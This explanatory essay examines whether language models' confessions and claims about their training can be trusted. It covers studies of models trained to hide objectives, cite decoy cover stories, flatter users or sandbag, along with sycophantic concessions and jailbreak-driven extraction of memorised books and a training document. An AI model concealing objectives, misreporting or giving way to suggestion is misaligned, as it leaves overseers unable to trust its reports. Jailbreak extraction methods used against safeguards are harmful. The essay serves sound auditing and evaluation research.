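In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the network that scores answers during post-training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams that did not know this objective then investigated the model, with auditing tools as well as conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) reports that prefills recovered only partial hints.

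In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later asked an open replica of the model 100 general questions about its behaviour. Its answers revealed 2 of its 52 planted or related behaviours. The researchers then attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had trained on other models to make them describe habits acquired in fine-tuning. With the adapter, the replica's answers correctly revealed 16 behaviours, but they never gave the reason behind them, which in every case was that the replica was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

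Sheshadri and colleagues extended this work to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The models often confessed when asked at first, so the researchers trained them not to. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. Letting it also use pressure techniques of the kind Cywiński and colleagues tested did not raise this rate (34.5–35%). When a second model generated many varied inputs for these techniques, the success rate rose to 52–58%.

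Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it confessed more readily than models that had learned it from sample conversations demonstrating it. The best pressure technique found the behaviour in over 80% of investigations of the models trained on documents. For models trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

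This is probably because a model trained on a document learns a description it can repeat, whereas demonstrations teach it only how to behave. Jailbreaks should therefore work better on models trained on written accounts of how they should behave, as Anthropic's are, than on models trained only on rated examples. This difference would also explain why Weiss could extract Anthropic's document about Claude's values, though his result doesn't mean that Claude could describe training that nobody had written down for it.

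Some of the most useful outputs in this study revealed a model's behavior indirectly. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator used this as a lead, then got its evidence by comparing how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been trained, whereas ordinary conversation rarely revealed it.

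### What may be left without the denial

When a jailbreak undoes a trained answer, the answer that replaces it is not necessarily truer. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that researchers can evaluate a lie detector only on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green, for example, is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* surveys seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and finds only limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

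The censored models do better by this standard. They sometimes give the correct answer without any pressure, and Qwen3-32B can usually classify its own false answers as false when they are presented as another model's. There is no comparable evidence for a hidden belief behind a denial of consciousness. Removing that denial, or a trained answer about which company built the model, may leave only the answer that the rest of the training text makes most likely.

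Pushing a model towards honesty can also produce false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues added an internal signal associated with honesty to their models, which then often admitted to misbehaviours they did not have. The investigator wasted time on these false confessions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

A jailbreak may also elicit a cover story. Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a secret objective in its system prompt, such as getting a user to open a suspicious link, and told it to keep this confidential. With a prefill, they recovered every detail of the objective. They then added an innocent decoy for the model to cite if caught. The model mentioned the decoy in 97–100% of interrogations under the same pressure, and recovery of the real details dropped by 40–48% in three of the four tasks. An investigator who stopped at the first admission might well have accepted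 the decoy, because it was plausible and came only after the model had stopped denying everything.

### Training models to admit things

Developers can also train a model to report honestly, which might avoid some of the problems with pressure. Li and colleagues took 385 school-level questions and made two short dialogues from each, one in which the assistant answered correctly and confirmed its answer was true, and one in which it answered falsely and then admitted it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 dialogues, none of which mentioned secret objectives, and tested it on four long tasks of the kind they had given Claude.

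Before this training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it almost always admitted to one when it had one, and claimed one it didn't have at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. A decoy made no difference in three of the four tasks.

The researchers also varied the training data to test what the model had learned. They used hard questions that it consistently got wrong, and trained it to give either the objectively correct verdict on its answers or the verdict that matched its belief. The effect on secret objectives mostly disappeared with the correct verdicts but largely survived with those that matched the model's belief. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes, so it cannot help if the model has no belief on the subject.

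There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, the training also made the model less likely to follow its system prompt when a user's instructions conflicted with it (compliance fell from 72% to 61%). The order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, so some of the new honesty may be disobedience, though Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. Second, the model could read its objectives in the prompt. The same method might not work for an objective that the model had acquired in training and could not put into words.

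OpenAI tried a related approach on a larger model in December 2025. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after some of its answers. Each confession listed the instructions the answer should have followed and assessed how well it did so. A separate reward depended only on whether the confession was complete and accurate. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

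In five evaluations of hallucination (stating invented information as fact), the model hallucinated and reported it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without reporting it in 2.9%. It reported a hallucination that had not happened in 11% of cases, and correctly reported none in 42.2%. About 78% of its reports of hallucination were correct, compared with about 94% of its reports of no hallucination.

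The next table compares several kinds of admission on the same scale. The likelihood ratios, the rates for GPT-5 Thinking and the 96% for GPT-4.1 are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and admission | Rate when true | Rate when false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no special training: "my last answer was inaccurate" | 78% | 27% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, judging the same answers as if another model wrote them | 81% | 8% | 9.7 |
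| Qwen3-VL-8B, no special training: "my last answer was inaccurate" | 21% | 52% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with an adapter: "I hide some of my abilities" | 33% | 16% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, trained to confess: "I hallucinated" | 93% | 21% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, trained to admit errors: "I have a secret objective" | about 96% | 0–1% | about 100 or more |

The smaller Qwen model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones, so its confession was evidence that the answer had been true. This estimate is rough because the model gave few true answers. The larger Qwen model judged its answers more accurately when they were not identified as its own, so an investigator might do better to present a model's earlier statement as somebody else's and ask the model to judge it than to demand a confession.

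GPT-5's ratio of 4.5 happens to equal the ratio for students whose interrogator had played down the offence. GPT-4.1's ratio is far higher, but it comes from only four tasks in which the truth was written in the prompt. The adapter's result is weak by comparison, though all ten methods that human auditors tried on the same models in an earlier study had failed.

Outsiders can use training for honest reports only if they can fine-tune the model or the developer does it for them. However much access they have, the model will not report behaviour that it does not identify as wrong, according to the account of OpenAI's work. None of these three projects taught a model to report which documents it had learned from or which other model had supplied its training data, the claims that people most often want to settle with a jailbreak.

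## Answers suggested by the questioner

When a model has no stored information about its own training, a question about that training can supply the answer. If a publisher asks a jailbroken model, "Which of our articles did you learn the most from?", any direct answer affirms that the model learned from the articles, because the question presupposes it.

### How a premise becomes an answer

The questioner's premise becomes part of the model's input, and nothing there marks it as unproven. When the question asks for a list of articles, a list fits it better than an objection does, so the model is often more likely to produce the list.

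Models also tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is that annotators prefer agreeable answers and post-training on their preferences teaches models to give them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by measuring sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on sample dialogues alone, models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Given two options, even the base models chose the one that matched the user's stated opinion 71–72% of the time.

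These models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and preference training may matter more in larger ones. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how much more often a model endorsed a choice when the user had already settled on it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, preference training increased this difference from 19 to 42 points.

Once a model has agreed, its agreement becomes part of the input for the next answer. If the publisher then asks how many articles the model read and from which years, the model can answer consistently only by adding to the story. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, a study of pushback by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), 84% of the concessions that remained at the end of a conversation had appeared right after the user's first push. Models do sometimes retract concessions; when the user's mood changed partway through, GPT-5.6-Luna had dropped more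 than half of its earlier ones by the last turn. Still, ten consistent answers in one conversation may all follow from a single early "yes", so they should not count as ten confirmations.

### ChatGPT's confession

Heaton's experiment, reported in April 2026, is an extended example of a questioner suggesting answers. He accused ChatGPT of breaking into his email and sending text messages to his contacts. He used tactics from the Reid technique, the confrontational interrogation method that most American police departments use.

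When Heaton accused ChatGPT of hacking his email, it denied it. He told it that things would go better if it confessed, but it kept insisting, correctly, that it could not have done it. It told him "I won't produce a false confession", according to *A Chatbot's False Confession* (Knox, 2026). Amanda Knox had herself made a coerced false confession in 2007, after Italian police questioned her for 53 hours over five days.

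Heaton then found the name of a real OpenAI employee and falsely told ChatGPT that this person had contacted him about a code flaw that had let it access his email. He told The Intercept that ChatGPT seemed to struggle because it knew the accusation was impossible but could not disprove his claims. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests a reason. Developers train assistants to follow users' wishes, so an assistant may accept a claim simply because it cannot refute it. Finally, Heaton offered to draft a confession himself, and eventually found wording that ChatGPT would endorse.

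That wording is odd for a confession. It opens by citing an OpenAI investigation that Heaton had invented, which supposedly found that "an OpenAI system associated with this ChatGPT session" had sent the texts because of an architectural flaw. ChatGPT uses "I" only after that, when it accepts the conclusion and offers to answer questions and help draft fixes. It never says "I sent the texts", and it gives no recipient, time or message. It also no longer mentions the email break-in.

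ChatGPT accepted a report that the hack had happened but did not claim to remember it. Accepting OpenAI's conclusion would have been reasonable if OpenAI really had investigated. But ChatGPT could not check, so it was presumably just as likely to accept the conclusion whether or not the hack had happened, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1. Kassin, who worries that nobody is safe if even a chatbot will confess, treats the statement as a full confession, which its wording does not support.

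This was also a single conversation with no control. Heaton used his tactics one after another, so nobody can tell whether the lie, the drafting or the length of the exchange made the difference. He adjusted the wording until ChatGPT agreed, and the article doesn't report how many versions ChatGPT rejected. For comparison, Heaton could have told ChatGPT, with the same employee's name and the same persistence, that the investigation had cleared it. If ChatGPT had accepted that just as readily, this would have shown that its acceptance depended on what Heaton told it.

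### How often models give way

Nobody appears to have published a version of Gudjonsson's suggestibility scale for language models. But researchers have measured something close to its "shift" by challenging models' answers, and something close to its "yield" by suggesting a different answer.

In 2024, Laban and colleagues asked ten models "Are you sure?" after they had answered. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

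More recent models keep their answers under pressure on some subjects but not on others. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, with extended reasoning switched off. After each model answered a question, the user pushed for a particular answer three times. If the question had a correct answer, the user always pushed for a wrong one.

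| Type of question | Conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, several clues needed | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The models conceded mostly when they could not check the user's claim. On the harder puzzles, they conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not. Two of the models were retested with maximum reasoning, and neither conceded on any puzzle.

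A claim about a model's own training data is hard to check in this sense, and more reasoning probably would not help, because the model has no clues to reason from. The closest case in the table is the unknowable quantity, where developers have trained models not to assert made-up figures. That training works unevenly, as Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never asserted the figure the user pushed, but Gemini 3 Flash asserted it in 35.6% of conversations.

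When a user disputes a model's answer, naming a different answer seems to influence the model more than the criticism does. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested the two separately with short factual questions, mostly on small open models. When a model's first answer was wrong, asking again almost never corrected it, but stating the right answer often did, even when the model wasn't told it had made a mistake. Stating a plausible wrong answer turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Telling the model only that it was wrong made its correct answers unstable but didn't steer them towards any particular alternative.

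Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found the same thing while auditing a sycophancy benchmark. In some conditions, the benchmark's scripted objection said only that the model was wrong. When they added the answer the user supposedly believed, the share of replies matching that answer rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. An investigator should therefore be as wary of a polite question that contains the answer as of a hostile one.

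Researchers disagree about how much the tone of the pressure matters. In the eight-model study, plainly repeating the answer won agreement in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more than adding fallacious arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that more aggressive challenges produced more agreement. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), Qwen 3.5 4B abandoned its answer between 22.2 points less often and 8.3 points more often than under the standard script, depending on how the challenge was reworded. The results may differ because Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues varied only what came before the sentence that pushed the answer, while the other researchers rewrote the whole challenge.

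Changing one word in a leading question can change how often a model agrees. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less often when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked a neutral question, so they seem to resist at least one kind of leading question. But 103 of the 106 models agreed more often when the question ended with "maybe?" instead of "right?", by 27 points on average. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?". A model that resists one leading question may therefore agree with another, and it may also reject a true suggestion because of how the user phrased it.

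### False confessions about training

Most of these experiments use trivia, puzzles and matters of taste, but *Did you lie?* includes a test on claims about training. Cooney, Africa and Irving put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the ordinary public version, which has no known hidden objective, and applied no pressure. It still gave four false confessions, including one that it had a "hidden objective", though it denied having a "secret objective".

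The researchers put the same questions to a version of Llama that did have a hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of reward models. It also admitted to a "hidden objective" and denied a "secret" one. It said yes to 3 of the 11 questions for which its true answer was yes, while the ordinary version said yes to 4, so a "yes" to these questions was not evidence of a hidden objective.

Some models falsely confess much more often than others. When the researchers asked about four other behaviours, such as inventing citations, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of its answers and two Qwen models in 0–2.5%. Llama also wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), while Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no false confessions.

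### Words put in the model's mouth

If models could recognise prefilled words as somebody else's, an investigator could ask a model whether a statement was its own. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), using ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They sent each model harmful requests, wrote the opening of a compliant answer, and let the model finish it. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

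When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B was the best at telling the difference, claiming 12.7% of its prefilled answers and about 87% of those it had written without interference. If it denies intending an answer, the odds that someone prefilled that answer rise by a factor of about 6.6. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters could barely distinguish the two, and some claimed prefilled answers more often than their own.

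Some of the models that did well probably recognised that the content was harmful, not that someone else had written it. When Nguyen and colleagues weakened the internal signal associated with refusal in six models, the difference between prefilled and natural answers almost vanished. Two Qwen models also failed to recognise harmless prefills, though both Gemma models tested could recognise them. "Yes, I was trained on your archive" is not harmful in this sense, so models like Qwen might well accept it as their own.

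The wording of the follow-up question also affected the models' answers. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models answered no nearly every time, whether or not anyone had.

Leading commercial models are better at recognizing text inserted into their answers, but they don't do so reliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences on trivial matters, such as whether it preferred independent or big-budget video games. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9–35% of the insertions and none of its untouched answers. If this model denies writing a text, that is therefore strong evidence of tampering, but its claim to have written one is only weak evidence against tampering, because it also claimed most of the inserted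 text.

Under the most favourable questioning, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But models almost never mentioned insertions unprompted, and they often relied on superficial cues such as writing style and hidden formatting marks. Some were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded.

A prefilled admission resembles a confession that the police have typed for a suspect to sign, but the suspect usually remembers who typed it and can say so later, as the Central Park teenagers did when they retracted their confessions. In a model's context, the inserted words appear among its own, with only their content and style as clues to their origin. People can also mistake altered words for their own. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which witnesses accepted altered versions of their earlier answers and then justified them.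 Heaton's draft was easier to trace than a prefill because he sent it as a message of his own.

### Controls that expose suggestion

An investigator should start with a fresh conversation and a question that doesn't contain the answer. But the wording of a neutral question also affects the answer. The 106 models Parikh tested answered yes to 48% of questions like "Is Luna the better choice?", but to 71% when the user asked "Should I go with Luna?" and to 31% when the question named both options. The measured effect of a leading question therefore depends on which neutral question the investigator compares it with.

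An investigator can avoid much of this problem by also sending the same leading message, worded just as forcefully, with a claim known to be false in place of the disputed one. If the model agrees with the false claim about as often, its agreement comes from the message. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, did something similar in linguistics. They found grammatical patterns that models appeared to recognise but human speakers do not, and simulated what would have happened if a linguist had proposed them as real. The tests would have "overwhelmingly confirmed" these false hypotheses.

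Everything else in the message has to stay the same. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the challenge to the original question, changing the wording only slightly. One model then gave in to the challenge 19.0 points more often, and another 7.8 points less often. They also drew 20 answers to each question, because a model that gives in a fifth of the time will seem never to give in if researchers look only at its most probable answer.

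Adding a sentence that mentions the disputed name without claiming anything about it helps to show whether a model is responding to the claim or just repeating a name it has recently seen. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses such sentences, along with others that say only that the user cares about getting the right answer.

To test for contamination, the questioner can plant a false detail, such as an invented code name for a dataset, and see whether the model repeats it. Psychologists use a similar design with eyewitnesses and compare them with a control group that never received the false detail. If the model includes the code name in its account, the other details could also have come from the questioner, or the model could have made them up. If the model corrects the code name to one that the questioner didn't know and can later verify, that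 is much better evidence than a "yes" to a suggested detail. The questioner should run this test in separate conversations, because the planted detail would contaminate any later statements.

This example illustrates these controls with invented numbers. A publisher tells a jailbroken model that it learned from the publisher's archive and asks it to confirm this. An investigator repeats the message in 50 new conversations. The investigator then sends it 50 more times, each time naming a different archive that is equally well known but that the developer provably left out of the training data. The investigator also asks a neutral question about each archive, including the publisher's.

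| Illustrative test | "Yes" for the disputed archive | "Yes" for archives left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| The message says the model learned from the archive | 47 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| The message asks whether it did, was not, or cannot tell | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The 47 confirmations are weak evidence, though they would look impressive in a court complaint, because the model also confirmed 78% of the false claims. A "yes" can therefore multiply the odds that the model learned from the archive by at most 1/0.78, or 1.28. If the publisher started with a probability of 20%, a "yes" would raise it to 24% at most. Under neutral questioning, the model said yes to the disputed archive hardly more often than to the others. When the investigator added a wrong delivery date to the leading message, 33 of 50 answers repeated it, so the dates in the model's account are not inside knowledge either.

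If the model had confirmed only one of the 50 false claims, the same "yes" would deserve far more attention. The likelihood ratio could then be at most 50. With so few cases, however, the true rate of false confirmations could be as high as about 11%, which would lower that maximum to about 9.

Newspapers must also have speculated as much about the archives left out of training as about the disputed one, because a model can repeat a rumour from its training data.

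## Training text reproduced word for word

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, and the questioner did not supply it, the passage is evidence about the model's training. Anyone can check it against the original instead of relying on what the model says about it.

Memorisation is the storage of training text in a model's weights, and extraction is getting the model to output that text. A model memorises only part of its training text, and users can extract only some of the memorised text.

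### Why long matches are strong evidence

A language model produces one token at a time, so the probability that it outputs a particular passage of n tokens is a product of n probabilities:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. If their geometric mean is p, the product is pⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the passage gets longer.

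| Average probability per token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

An average of 50% would be high for ordinary prose that the model has never seen. Memorised text can be much more probable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 1 30B had a 35% chance of continuing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. For a long passage, then, P(S | H) can be substantial while P(S | not H) is close to zero, which makes the likelihood ratio very large.

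A chance match remains very unlikely even after thousands of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of matching a passage by luck, the chance is still only 1 in 10¹¹ after ten thousand attempts.

The calculation depends on how predictable the passage is, so researchers also measure false matches directly. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. They gave the model the 50 tokens before each passage and checked whether it reproduced the passage exactly. The last two columns below are calculated from their match rates.

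| Length of exact match | Passages in the training data | Later passages | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 | 51% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 18 | 82% |

The model's general skill at predicting text would produce about a quarter of the short matches. The rate of false matches at 50 tokens comes from a single later passage, and the researchers found that its text had been in the training data after all. The ratio of 18 is probably too low, then, but proving a much higher one would require more than 5,000 control passages.

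### Matches that prove less than they seem to

Some long passages are predictable or widely copied. Licence texts, copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries appear on thousands of web pages, so reproducing one is almost no evidence that a model was trained on any particular source.

Quotations cause a similar problem. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced text from four small parts of the book, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned these famous passages from other sources. An investigator has to find out where else a passage appears before tying it to one book.

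The prompt can also supply the text. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues told a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages, it repeated those from its training data and those from outside it equally well. A subtler example is a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. Success with this method does not show that the model memorised the sentence. In their tests on Llama 2 13B, it worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

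*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The study gave the models detailed summaries of excerpts from the book and collected 100 answers to each. A book of 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 answers, containing roughly 100 times as much text as the book. With that much text about the same events, many five-word phrases would match by chance.

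The summaries also often contained exact phrases from the book. The study removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but Cooper argues that the prompts may still have leaked some of the text. The study also did not report running the same procedure on books the models had never seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that extraction is impossible in such negative controls, so any match must be a false positive.

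Cooper co-wrote most of the recent extraction studies and is defending a standard they use, but anyone could check the objection by running the procedure on a book written after training and seeing what percentage it gives. Cooper also accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. The models may well have memorised a lot, but the 85–90% figure does not show how much. Cooper made the objection public because people involved in or considering copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the figure.

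### Checking outputs against an independent source

Researchers in the early extraction studies had to judge whether an output was training text without access to the training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2. They looked for samples that were much more predictable to GPT-2 than to a comparison system, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program. This filtered out text that any system can predict easily, such as a phrase repeated many times.

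The researchers selected 1,800 candidate passages from the model's output and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the real training data and confirmed that 604 were memorised, including news stories, software licences and the contact details of private individuals. Some of the memorised passages appeared in only one training document. The check did not confirm the other two-thirds, even though the researchers had picked them as likely cases, so a model's high confidence in a text is not enough to show that it saw the text in training.

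Searching by hand was slow, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, combined four large public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte corpus and indexed it for automatic searching. They looked for any run of at least 50 tokens that a model's output shared with the corpus, excluding runs with little information, such as repeated spaces.

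In a test, the corpus shared no run longer than 25 tokens with news articles written after its largest collections were compiled, apart from direct quotations. The minimum was then set at 50 tokens, double that length, to be safe.

Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output tokens in ordinary use fell inside a match, suggesting that it had memorised almost nothing. A jailbreak that disrupted its usual chat style raised the rate about 150-fold. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, but the researchers did not need its cooperation or the model's statements about its training. They told the company about the weakness 90 days before publishing.

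However, researchers cannot use a public corpus to confirm a passage from a private document, which is often what people hope to extract when they ask a model about its own training.

### Whole books

Later studies recovered much longer texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

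A low average rate of memorisation can hide a book memorised in full. Llama 3.1 70B contained a complete novel but had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, so a developer could truthfully describe memorisation as rare.

As a control, the researchers ran their test on books published in 2025, after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, none of the text came close to their threshold for extraction. The most probable passage in one novel had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated, 13 orders of magnitude below that threshold.

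These open models had no safeguards to get past. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening from each book, had the model produce the rest, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

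| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

An 821-word match cannot be a coincidence, so even the 4% from GPT-4.1 is very strong evidence that the text of the first chapter was in its training data. The jailbreak removed a refusal but did not supply the text. Gemini and Grok produced similar evidence without a jailbreak, which also suggests that it was not the source.

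The control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening well enough for the researchers to proceed.

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the most successful run, so the table does not rank the models. It also shows an unusually successful case, since they tried 13 books and most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of them still in copyright. These figures do not show how much the many models released since then would reproduce.

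Some outputs resembled a book without reproducing it. GPT-4.1 continued George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters, setting and plot, but most of the wording differed from the novel's. A reader who vaguely remembered the novel might have mistaken this for the real text, but the researchers did not count any of it as reproduction. A model could learn to write such scenes from summaries, reviews and fan sites.

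### Text from post-training

Post-training data is often more relevant to claims about how a developer shaped a model. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (*Extracting alignment data in open models*, 2025) recovered such data from OLMo 2, whose developers published the data, and from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained by reinforcement learning. Their method requires control over a model's input format, which users of closed models usually lack.

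Few of the outputs matched a training example closely enough to pass a conventional test of similar wording, but many had the same content with small changes. For example, OLMo 2 produced an arithmetic question from its training data with the same sum, answer and explanation, but different wrong options. Its wording scored about 0.70 for similarity, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while a network that compares texts by meaning scored the pair at 0.986. Barbero and colleagues estimate that tests of wording miss at least nine-tenths of the training data that can be recovered with small changes like these.

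The researchers have a good case that exact matching misses a lot. But the argument from length is much weaker for similar meaning than for exact words. Many maths questions resemble one another, so a model trained on thousands of them could write a new one that happens to be close to an old one. The researchers also chose their threshold for similar meaning by looking at examples and judging which were clearly memorised. A match in meaning is reasonable evidence about the kind of data a developer used, but weaker evidence that the data included a particular document.

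### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 recited

The best-known extracted statement about a model's own training is largely accurate but came with a false account of its origin. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Richard Weiss tried to get the model to output its system prompt. Several of its answers included a section called "soul_overview", which described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

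Weiss first thought the model might have made the text up. Willison quotes him as saying that, since Claude 4, he had grown used to models inventing sections at the start of their system messages. But this section seemed unusually specific, so he regenerated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. He concluded that the text was not in the system prompt and that Anthropic had used it in training.

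Willison saw the document but did not write about it until somebody had confirmed it. On 2 December 2025 he reported that Amanda Askell had done so. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* describes her as a philosopher on the company's technical staff. Askell wrote that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, the stage in which a model learns from chosen examples. She cautioned that the versions people extract sometimes contain errors, but called most of them "pretty faithful" to the original.

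Claude had wrongly presented the text as part of its system message. The length alone made that doubtful, since the extracted text ran to about 14,000 tokens, while Willison's comparison of the later constitution with the published system prompt for Opus 4.5 implies that the prompt had at most about 3,500. Someone who relied on the model's description could have wrongly announced that Anthropic was secretly adding a long document to every conversation. Or they could have checked the published system prompt, found no such section, and dismissed a largely accurate text as a hallucination.

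The output was valuable as a sample of memorized text, although it misidentified the source. The model's weights stored the words but no reliable record of where they came from, much like the models that Khalifa and colleagues found could not name their sources. A request for a system message may also have suggested the label, since any text the model produced in reply would look like an answer.

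The section's name was also informative. Askell said that people at Anthropic had come to call the document the "soul doc", "which Claude clearly picked up on". Weiss had asked for a system message, and Anthropic had not announced a document with that name. The model's output therefore included a detail that Weiss apparently did not know and Anthropic later confirmed. Most of the false confessions Garrett studied lacked such details.

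On 21 January 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had published the full constitution, which is about two and a half times as long as the extracted text. The publication supports Weiss's find, but it cannot show how accurately Claude had reproduced the earlier document. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising it, so a difference between the two texts could be an error by the model or a later change by the company.

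### What agreement between runs shows

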